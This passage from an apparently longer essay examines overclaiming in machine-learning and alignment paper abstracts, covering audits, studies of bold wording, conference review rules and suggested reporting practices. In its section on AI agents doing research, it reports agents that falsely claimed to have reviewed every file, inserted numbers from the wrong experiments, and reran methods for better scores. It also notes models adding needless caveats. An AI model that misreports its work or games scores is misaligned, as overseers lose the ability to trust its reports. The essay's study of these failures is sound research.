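| ICLR | 29 | 30 | 24 |
| NeurIPS | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| AAAI (general AI) | 37 | 39 | 36 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 53 | 46 | 41 |
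| ACL (language processing) | 33 | 28 | 20 |
| **All six** | 33 | 31 | 29 |

Only AAAI and CVPR were above 30% in every year from 2021 to 2025. The overall share fell slightly, but the conferences grew so fast that the number of matching abstracts doubled, from 2,863 to 5,974. The search also catches sentences such as "state-of-the-art models fail this test" and misses claims such as "our model performs best", so it measures how common the phrase is rather than how many papers overstate their results.

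*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, to estimate how often claims to outperform earlier methods are wrong. The papers covered image classification and segmentation (outlining a structure such as a tumour). More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance. The median classification paper had 500 test images and a lead of 0.01 in accuracy, which is a difference of five images.

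The researchers then estimated the probability that each paper's top method was really no better than the runner-up. That probability depends on the size of the lead, the number of test images and how closely the two methods' results agree from image to image. Papers don't report that agreement, so the researchers estimated it from other data. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers.

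The expected share of false claims is between 19% and 38% in classification and between 9% and 23% in segmentation, well below 86%. The low end of each range assumes that every paper has the lowest probability of a false claim in its band, and the high end assumes the highest. That probability is at most 50%, because the method with the better score is at least as likely as not to be better. These figures cover only chance variation in the test images, so weak baselines or tuning on the test data would raise them.

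In *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan looked for spin in 423 medical AI studies published in 2023. In 56%, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results, and 24% recommended changes to clinical practice without testing the model on outside data. Their broader counts are harder to interpret. They found strong phrases such as "clearly shows" in 71% of the studies, but such phrases can be accurate when the results are clear. They also counted "might" among the words that subtly strengthen a finding, although it usually weakens one.

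*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) makes a complaint much like Armstrong's, but about physics research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. James and colleagues report that machine learning papers rarely contradict their own claims but often word them more strongly than their evidence warrants.

### The gap for alignment papers

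No published audit seems to have measured how often alignment papers as a group overstate their results. The closest is a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which checked ten alignment papers for five practices.

| Practice | Papers (of 10) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40% |
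| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk in substance | 9 | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

Only the three papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and the one on robustness had worst-case results. The six papers on training from human feedback or on interpretability had none. Navaie did all the classification alone and calls the figures indicative. A study of at least 30 papers, with two people doing the classification, is under way.

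None of the five practices involves comparing an abstract with the paper's tables. The high score for limitations is encouraging, but a paper can discuss its limitations and still omit them from the abstract, as the WMDP paper did with its losses in virology.

Related audits don't show how often AI safety papers overstate their results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which audits how academic papers describe AI capabilities, names *Safetywashing* as its closest precedent in AI safety. But *Safetywashing* measured what safety benchmarks track, not whether each paper's claims matched its results. Singh checked no-loss claims, but only about compressed models. The medical-imaging percentages can't simply be applied to alignment, because they depend on that field's small test sets and the typical performance leads of one method over another.

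### Separating tone from results

An abstract may sound bold because of how it is written or because the results are strong, and counting words can't separate the two. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) therefore compared each abstract with other abstracts for the same results. They sampled 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and used a language model to extract the methods and results from each. A model then wrote 30 new abstracts per paper, each in the style of a different character, such as an overly cautious statistician or a named researcher like Geoffrey Hinton. Another model compared the original with each of the 30 and chose the abstract in each pair that made the stronger claims.

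To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some chess ratings. If two abstracts have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ is judged bolder than } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

An abstract that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being judged the bolder of the two. The real abstracts scored from −4.74 to 4.53. When 42 people with computer science degrees made some of the same comparisons, their majority verdict matched the model's in 88% of 69 comparisons. Only 24 of those included a real abstract, so this is better evidence for the model's verdicts on artificial abstracts than on real ones.

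Average boldness fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. The group averages in the paper's appendix give a mean of about −1.0 for 2017 to 2023 and −0.6 for 2024 and 2025. An average abstract from the later period would therefore be judged bolder than an average one from the earlier period about 60% of the time. Applied fields such as computer vision used the boldest language and theoretical fields the most restrained. Papers on safety, fairness, privacy and interpretability, which the study groups together, were in between.

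Qiu and colleagues link the rise to AI writing tools. They divided 2,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by boldness and estimated how much of each group's text AI had written. The estimate was 9.0% for the most restrained group and 20.9% for the boldest. They call the increase monotonic, but their table shows four small drops. To check that the detector wasn't mistaking bold prose for AI prose, they ran it on papers from 2017 to 2023, and it found almost no AI text at any level of boldness.

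In the abstract and introduction, the researchers write that AI writing tools "largely" drove the rise, but where they present the evidence, they conclude more cautiously that it is "more consistent with" these tools than with an independent change in authors' habits. A rough calculation favours the more cautious wording. The artificial abstracts were on average about one point bolder than real ones from before 2024. The detector attributed about 15% of the later text to AI, but it recognized only 57% of the text in the artificial abstracts, which were entirely AI-written, so the true share may be closer to 27%. If authors' AI-written text resembled the artificial abstracts, it would have raised average boldness by 0.15 to 0.26 points, compared with an observed rise of 0.4.

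### Citations and acceptance

Papers with bolder abstracts get more attention. After controlling for average reviewer score, subfield and year, Qiu and colleagues found that one extra point of boldness was associated with about 25 more citations (95% interval 12 to 37) and about three more mentions in news outlets and blogs. One extra point in the average reviewer score was associated with about 89 more citations. Boldness may not cause the extra attention, since well-known research groups might write more boldly and would be cited more anyway, and the analysis didn't control for the authors' reputation.

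Overclaiming may also affect citations differently from sounding ambitious. The researchers asked a model to read each abstract alongside the results and rate how much the abstract overclaimed, from 1 to 10. Each extra point was associated with about 26 fewer citations, though this estimate was barely significant.

The study found almost no correlation (−0.015) between how boldly an abstract was worded and reviewers' average scores. With thousands of papers in the sample, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.01, which rules out any sizeable overall correlation. The study did not test whether bold abstracts help papers get accepted, but acceptance depends heavily on reviewers' scores, so bold wording probably does little to help.

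### What might encourage overstatement

Reviewers may encourage overstatement. Oh writes that they routinely ask for comparisons with the state of the art, so an author who ignores the convention takes a risk. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers accept weak arguments when the results are strong, partly because a rejected paper may be resubmitted elsewhere with the same flaws. They also say an experienced researcher advised one of them to add equations to a paper because equations impress reviewers. These accounts are plausible, but neither paper measured how often reviewers make such requests or how authors respond. If reviewers reward high scores rather than bold wording, the pressure would mainly affect which baselines and benchmarks authors choose.

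Competition for attention is the best-supported explanation, because bolder abstracts get more citations and news coverage even when reviewers rated the papers equally. Researchers could exaggerate without meaning to, by imitating the abstracts they see most often, which tend to be the bold ones.

The evidence that funding encourages overstatement is anecdotal. Lipton and Steinhardt report that investors sometimes fund a startup on the strength of a single paper, and that in Lipton's experience media coverage can attract them. They admit that it is hard to tell whether exaggerated papers drew the investors or the investors encouraged the exaggeration. Grants may work differently, and there seems to be no study of how investment or grants affect claims in alignment research.

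The link that Qiu and colleagues found between AI writing and overstatement comes from papers submitted by 2025, and newer models can weaken claims instead. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When they asked only for polishing, no model added unsupported qualifications. When they asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%.

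Much of the caution in the models' rewrites was justified. Two PhD students checked 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's rewrites, most of which it appeared to have retracted, against the full papers. They agreed that 28 of its 48 changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. However, they also agreed that 36 of 60 qualifications added by three models gave a careful reader no new information.

When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifying text, AI reviewers' scores for soundness fell by 1.1 points out of 10, though this may also have removed some useful content. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's cautious versions harder to read than its polished ones. The effect of AI on overstatement therefore depends on the model and on what authors ask it to do. If conferences rely more on AI reviewers, authors may also have a reason to add unnecessary caveats.

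### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now run experiments as well as write about them, so errors can enter a claim before anyone drafts an abstract. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of 53 numbers that the agents' files did not support, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic, and the other six were not in the files. A misplaced number looks plausible, and a single one can create or hide an exception to a claim about every benchmark.

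Agents also misreport how much work they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a company's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. A file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files.

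The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents led them to open more files, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. None of the tasks was to write a research paper. But "I reviewed every file" and "we tested every benchmark" are similar claims, and a supervisor would need the agent's logs to check either.

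Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* is an example from alignment. They had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten problems, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and for every problem the top-ranked method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the gains were not just overfitting.

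The claim that the methods preserve general capability is weaker. The summary describes them as "largely preserving general capability", and the conclusion drops "largely". The agents' methods had to pass tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but a method failed only if its 95% interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by roughly 11 points and still pass. The reported methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. If the results were independent, chance alone would produce ten falls out of ten about once in a thousand times. Some problems used the same starting model, so the results aren't fully independent, but the loss is probably real. Chen and colleagues say in the appendix that the check "rules out a collapse" but does not certify that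 capability is unchanged.

Running many experiments also makes lucky results more likely. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score. They acknowledge that an honest search through many methods has a similar effect. If 150 methods were equally good, the best measured score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high. An author who reports the best-scoring method therefore needs to test it again on fresh data.

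### Whether strong results or expert readers solve the problem

Bold language might simply be a sign of good work, since authors with strong results have good reason to write confidently. The lack of correlation between boldness and reviewer scores doesn't rule this out, because Qiu and colleagues compared each abstract with others for the same results, which deliberately removes the boldness that the results would justify. The medical-imaging study is better evidence against this explanation. More than 80% of those papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, although typical leads were small and few authors tested them. A claim this common does little to distinguish strong results from weak ones.

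The other defence is that experts know to discount these sentences. Reviewers' scores fit this view, since bold abstracts don't seem to affect them. But reviewers read the whole paper, while most readers spend less time on it, and errors can spread among specialists too. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a paper that offered a loosely defined explanation of why batch normalization, a common training technique, works. Later authors repeated the explanation as "well-known", though other research suggested that it was wrong.

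Discounting also puts careful authors at a disadvantage. A reader who assumes that everyone exaggerates will take "higher on average, with two exceptions" as a sign of a weak paper, even if a rival paper that claims to "outperform all baselines" has more exceptions in its tables. Oh argues that authors can't fix the problem individually because of this disadvantage.

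## What reviewers should ask authors to show

The main machine-learning conferences already tell reviewers to check whether a paper's results support its claims, but their 2026 rules give less guidance on how much evidence is enough and what should happen to a paper that has too little.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist that authors complete and attach to their papers, based partly on an earlier reproducibility checklist. The 2026 version has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or not applicable. The first is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's "contributions and scope". According to the guidance, claims should reflect "how much the results can be expected to generalize". A careful answer would expose most over-general claims, but authors who believe their abstract will answer yes.

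Reviewers make a separate judgement. The table summarizes the instructions they receive from NeurIPS (2026), ICML (2026), ICLR and ACL Rolling Review.

| Venue | What reviewers judge | Where a mismatch counts |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Whether claims are well supported and authors are honest about weaknesses | Score for quality |
| ICML | Whether evidence adequately supports the central claims | Score for soundness; "fair" or "poor" needs a written reason |
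| ICLR | Whether the paper supports its claims (one of four key questions) | Recommendation to accept or reject |
| ACL Rolling Review | Whether the claims have an appropriate scope | Score for soundness, which the review must justify |

ACL Rolling Review has the most detailed rules. It gives reviewers codes for common faults, including claims about a wider population than the authors tested, poorly tuned baselines, and "best" results from an unknown number of trials. Its examples of inappropriate scope include treating a few question-answering benchmarks as a measure of "reasoning" and treating language models of one size as representative of language models in general.

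None of the four sets a specific penalty for an overstated abstract. NeurIPS can reject a paper for collusion, plagiarism or shrinking the page margins. But a "no" on its checklist is generally not grounds for rejection, and the guidelines don't set a penalty for a wrong "yes". This leniency makes sense, because authors would stop answering "no" if it led to rejection. ACL Rolling Review is stricter about careless answers. Since December 2024, it may reject a paper without review if, for example, the authors answered "yes" to every question, including those that don't apply to their work.

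Reviewers therefore decide how much a mismatch matters. ICLR gives them an example of a good review, taken from an earlier conference, that recommends rejection for four reasons. The review mentions an "over-claim not supported by the results" only as the tenth of eleven examples of imprecise writing.

Authors can usually correct the wording without delaying the paper. ICLR lets them revise the paper during the discussion with reviewers. NeurIPS doesn't, but it expects authors to update accepted papers in response to reviewers' comments and lets them make minor edits to the abstract.

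### Evidence for each kind of claim

Reviewers should base their requests for evidence on what the paper claims. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that a paper needs only enough evidence for its own claims, and that any further experiment is a suggestion rather than a reason to reject. A paper that claims the highest mean score on five benchmarks needs little more than its table of scores. The list below is for papers that claim a method is better on every benchmark or causes no loss in performance.

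| Claim | What authors should show | New experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Better on every benchmark | Every method's score on every benchmark and model, with a count of wins, ties and losses | No |
| | A list of benchmarks, models and rivals, fixed before the final tests | No, but it takes planning |
| | A 95% interval for each lead | No |
| | Results from several training seeds | Yes, including training |
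| | The number of settings tried for each method, and the data used to choose among them | No, unless tuning was unequal |
| No loss of ability | A margin for each benchmark, with a reason, fixed before testing | No, but it takes planning |
| | An interval for the change on each benchmark | No |
| | The worst result, stated in the abstract | No |
| | Tests of wrongful refusals and other abilities at risk | Yes, but no training |
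| Both | Each model's result on each test item | No |

Fixing the list of benchmarks in advance prevents authors from choosing the ones where their method happened to win. Krishnamachari recommends publishing the full list and reporting every result on it. He argues that a short paragraph on where a method does not help is more credible than "a uniform sweep of victories". Authors who didn't plan ahead can still name every benchmark they ran, including any they left out of the paper. Authors can also add a benchmark later if they label it as a late addition.

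Reviewers can look for signs of missing results in authors' checklist answers. NeurIPS asks whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. ACL Rolling Review asks for the total computing power used across all experiments. If the total is far above what the reported runs would need, reviewers have reason to ask what else the authors tried, though debugging may account for some of the difference.

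Authors should state which sources of variation each confidence interval covers, because an interval that covers only the choice of test questions doesn't measure how much results would vary if the model were retrained. NeurIPS tells authors to do this for error bars. ACL Rolling Review also asks whether each number comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs.

Seeds are the most expensive item, and how many authors need depends on the size of the lead. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. With $n$ runs of each method, the 95% interval for the lead extends

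$$t_{2n-2} \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

points to either side, where $t_{2n-2}$ is the multiplier from Student's t distribution, which replaces 1.96 when there are few runs. This comes to 2.3 points with three runs of each method, 1.5 with five and 0.9 with ten. Three runs are therefore plenty for a 5-point lead and far too few for a 1-point lead.

Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds, but that advice is for computing experiments in general, many of them simulations that need little compute. For *Alignment Pretraining*, one run would take about 20,000 GPU hours, so ten would take about 200,000. Authors in that position could measure the variation between seeds on a smaller model and say that they did so, although the variation may differ on the larger one.

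The abstract should report the worst result because an average hides it, as with virology in the WMDP paper. For a method that teaches refusal, the worst result may well be on harmless requests.

Releasing item-level results lets other people calculate paired intervals, count flips and apply their own margin. At one character per answer, a model's right-or-wrong results on all 14,042 MMLU questions take up only about 14 kilobytes. On safety benchmarks, the answers may contain dangerous instructions. Authors can then release the marks and withhold the text, though outsiders won't be able to check whether the judge marked the answers correctly. Reviewers can request these files but usually can't insist, because NeurIPS does not allow rejection merely for missing code unless the code is central to the contribution.

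A good request lets authors either add evidence or narrow the claim. NeurIPS encourages reviewers to say what would change their score. For example, authors can answer this request in an afternoon: "The abstract claims better results on all benchmarks, but the method loses on two of six. Please name the exceptions or limit the claim to the average. Either change would resolve this concern."

### Rewriting two abstracts

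An invented abstract contains the sentence "Our defence consistently outperforms existing methods across models and attacks." The experiments compared the defence with four rivals on two 8-billion-parameter models and six jailbreak benchmarks, for a total of 48 comparisons. The defence did better in 43, tied in two and did worse in three, all on multi-turn attacks. On average, 9% of attacks succeeded against the defence, compared with 14% against the best rival, and the interval for the difference was 3 to 7 percentage points.

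The authors could write instead:

> On two 8-billion-parameter models, our defence reduced average attack success to 9%, compared with 14% for the best of four rivals (95% interval for the difference: 3 to 7 points). It did better in 43 of 48 comparisons and worse in three, all of which involved multi-turn attacks.

This version is longer, but it makes the result look at least as good. Adding only "may" or "in some settings" to the original would weaken the claim without telling readers where the defence fails.

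The next sentence of the same abstract is "It does so without degrading general capabilities." The authors set a margin of 2 points in advance and used paired comparisons, with these results on one of the models:

| Test | Items | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14,042 | −0.3 (−0.7 to +0.1) |
| Mathematics | 1,319 | −0.9 (−2.4 to +0.6) |
| Coding | 164 | +0.6 (−4.3 to +5.5) |
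| Harmless requests refused | 250 | +5.2 (+1.7 to +8.7) |

None of the three ability scores fell significantly, so many authors would think the original sentence was justified. But only the knowledge result rules out a 2-point loss, and the model now refuses more harmless requests. A more accurate version would be:

> On one model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 6% to 11%. Any loss of knowledge was below 1 point, but our tests could not rule out losses as large as 2.4 points in mathematics and 4.3 in coding.

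A developer could act on this, for instance by running a larger coding test before adopting the method. Neither rewrite required a new experiment.

### Checklists in medicine and machine learning

Clinical medicine had a similar reporting problem decades ago, and Oh's *Position* presents its response as a model. The CONSORT checklist requires authors to disclose how they ran a randomized trial. Its 2008 extension for abstracts asks for the main outcome in each group, the size of the effect with its precision, and important harms. An equivalent alignment abstract would give each method's score, the lead with its confidence interval, and the worst loss of ability.

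GRADE, another medical framework, rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Assessors lower the quality rating if results are imprecise, inconsistent or indirect. Results are indirect if they come from a different population than the one of interest. By that standard, even a very precise result on one Qwen model would be only indirect evidence about language models in general.

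Oh writes that CONSORT and GRADE both improved practice but gives no measurements. There is some evidence for CONSORT from Turner and colleagues (2012), who combined 50 evaluations in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials published in medical journals?* On 25 of 27 measures, reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals, so the results may reflect better journals being more likely to endorse CONSORT.

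Journals seem to improve reporting more by enforcing a guideline than by endorsing it. *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts in high impact medical journals* (Hopewell et al., 2012) followed five leading journals before and after the CONSORT extension for abstracts appeared. Abstracts became more complete in the journals whose editors actively enforced the extension, but did not improve comparably in the others. Both studies measured whether authors reported the required information, which is easier than drawing a conclusion that matches it.

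Machine learning has similar checklists. Kapoor and colleagues published REFORMS in 2024 for sciences that use machine learning, and it includes questions about how far findings generalize. There seem to be no studies of whether it has changed what authors report. Oh criticizes current standards for focusing on whether others could repeat a result and neglecting whether a comparison between methods is valid. James and colleagues credit the NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review checklists with improving research, but note that reviewers still have to check by hand whether the evidence supports the claims.

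*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a NeurIPS test of whether AI could help authors complete the conference's checklist. Before the 2024 deadline, authors were offered an assistant based on GPT-4. For each question, the model read the paper with the authors' answer and justification, then suggested improvements. Only the paper's authors saw its comments.

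The assistant received 234 submissions, including 40 papers that authors submitted twice. Of the 78 people who answered the survey, more than 70% found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would change their paper or their answers. But they were volunteers who chose to reply, and Goldberg and colleagues don't claim that the assistant caused the later improvements. Among 52 authors who described problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

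The trial also showed a weakness that a better model might not fix. Authors who resubmitted a paper tended to write much longer justifications, which could reflect real additions or an attempt to satisfy the assistant. When the researchers used AI to rewrite the justifications, the assistant became significantly more lenient, even toward fabricated ones. For claims about benchmarks, it would be safer to have the assistant ignore the justification and compare the abstract with the table.

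### What Oh and Schaeffer propose

When gains are narrow or inconsistent, Oh wants authors to write phrases like "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error" instead of "state-of-the-art". Because readers may soon take these phrases as claims of general superiority too, he also asks for the share of benchmarks won and the effect size, which are harder to misread than any label.

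He advises reviewers to ask only whether the wording fits the reported statistics; they don't need to run his three checks. For example, a paper should not use "significantly outperform" for a method that does worse than its competitors on a substantial fraction of tasks. He also asks reviewers to think twice before writing "compare with the latest SOTA" or "add more baselines", because such requests push authors to pursue small leads over other methods.

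Reviewers can mostly reconcile that last piece of advice with the need for strong, well-tuned competing methods by basing their request on the paper's claim. An author who claims to beat existing methods needs to include the best of them, while an author who explains why a known method fails may not need any.

Oh suggests that conferences add a question about wording to reviewer guidelines and a prompt about robustness to submission checklists. The 2026 rules already include much of the first suggestion, so the second would change more. He also wants public leaderboards to show confidence intervals or the share of benchmarks won. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, already reports intervals.

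These measures apply before publication. To correct errors that reviewers miss, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper *Position* that conferences should have a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would give critical re-examinations of published work the same kind of prominence as the original. They include a sample submission about a paper that ICLR chose for an oral presentation in 2025. Three of them also wrote the critique of min-p, so they have first-hand experience of the problem and some personal interest in the solution.

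The proposal would fill a gap. NeurIPS now lets authors submit a paper as a "negative result", but the result has to be surprising and change how researchers approach an important question. A finding that a popular safety method fails on most new models might qualify, but showing that an abstract's claim leaves out three rows of the paper's own table probably would not, although it could be just as useful to someone choosing a method.

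A refutations track would still be slow, and the original claim would spread while critics did their work. It could also attract people who want to attack a competitor. Organizers could reduce that risk by publishing the original authors' reply alongside each critique and holding critics to the same rules on scope. RobertM's post on "The Hot Mess of AI" itself needed a correction of this kind. For simple mismatches between an abstract and a table, a public comment and a corrected abstract would be quicker than a second paper.

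### Objections to stricter reporting

Stricter reporting could favour rich laboratories. A large company can train every method with ten seeds and tune every competing method, while a university group may be able to afford only one run of each. However, eight of the ten items listed above usually need no new experiments if authors plan ahead and keep their outputs. Conference policies also protect small groups to some extent. NeurIPS reminds reviewers that authors may lack the computing power for large experiments, and ICLR says that extra experiments should be limited in scope.

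NeurIPS also accepts "too computationally expensive" as a reason for leaving out error bars. That is a fair reason for not having the evidence, but it doesn't justify a claim that depends on it. A group that could do only one run should make a smaller claim, and reviewers should not mark the paper down for doing so. Richer groups will still have an advantage because they can gather the evidence for broader claims, but lowering the standard would not give smaller groups that evidence.

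Reviewers' time may be the tighter limit. ACL Rolling Review (2026) describes a "reviewing crisis" in which submissions are growing far faster than the number of people able to review them. In May 2026 it received about 17,000 submissions, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. NeurIPS needs about 92,000 reviews, so an extra 15 minutes per review would add about 23,000 hours.

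Authors know which results each claim rests on, so they could do most of the work of matching claims to evidence. They could attach a short table that lists each main claim, the results it covers and any exceptions. Reviewers would then check a few entries rather than reconstruct the whole argument. NeurIPS already asks authors who answer "yes" to a checklist question to point to the relevant section, so the table would extend an existing practice.

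The NeurIPS trial and the blanket "yes" answers at ACL Rolling Review give reason to worry that authors would fill in such a table without thinking. Questions that require a number are harder to answer carelessly than those that require only a yes. For example, anyone with the paper can check the answer to "In how many of the comparisons covered by your claim did your method do worse?" Hopewell's results suggest that someone at the conference would have to check these answers, at least for a random sample of papers.

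Conferences could also test whether the requirement works. NeurIPS runs randomized experiments on its review process every year. It could require a table of claims from a randomly chosen half of authors, then have people who don't know which authors were chosen compare each paper's final abstract with its results. This would provide stronger evidence than any of the medical studies, because the requirement would be assigned at random.

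Careful authors might also lose out to bold ones, which is Oh's main reason for wanting rules that apply to everyone. Bold wording seems to bring citations rather than higher review scores, so a careful author would be more at risk of losing attention than of being rejected. ICML and NeurIPS both tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, though that doesn't mean reviewers do so. Authors can protect themselves by being specific, as in "better in 43 of 48 comparisons", which is accurate and still sounds impressive.

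Finally, reviewers themselves may demand top results. The organizers of a 2021 language-processing conference wrote in ACL's *Reviewing Advice* that some reviewers had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art.

ICLR says that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not grounds for rejection by itself, and NeurIPS reminds area chairs that new approaches can't be expected to match the best results at first. ACL Rolling Review goes further and says that missing the state of the art is not an issue if the authors never claimed to reach it. Authors who narrow their claims therefore also remove the justification for demanding state-of-the-art results. If a reviewer demands them anyway, the authors can report the review to the area chair.
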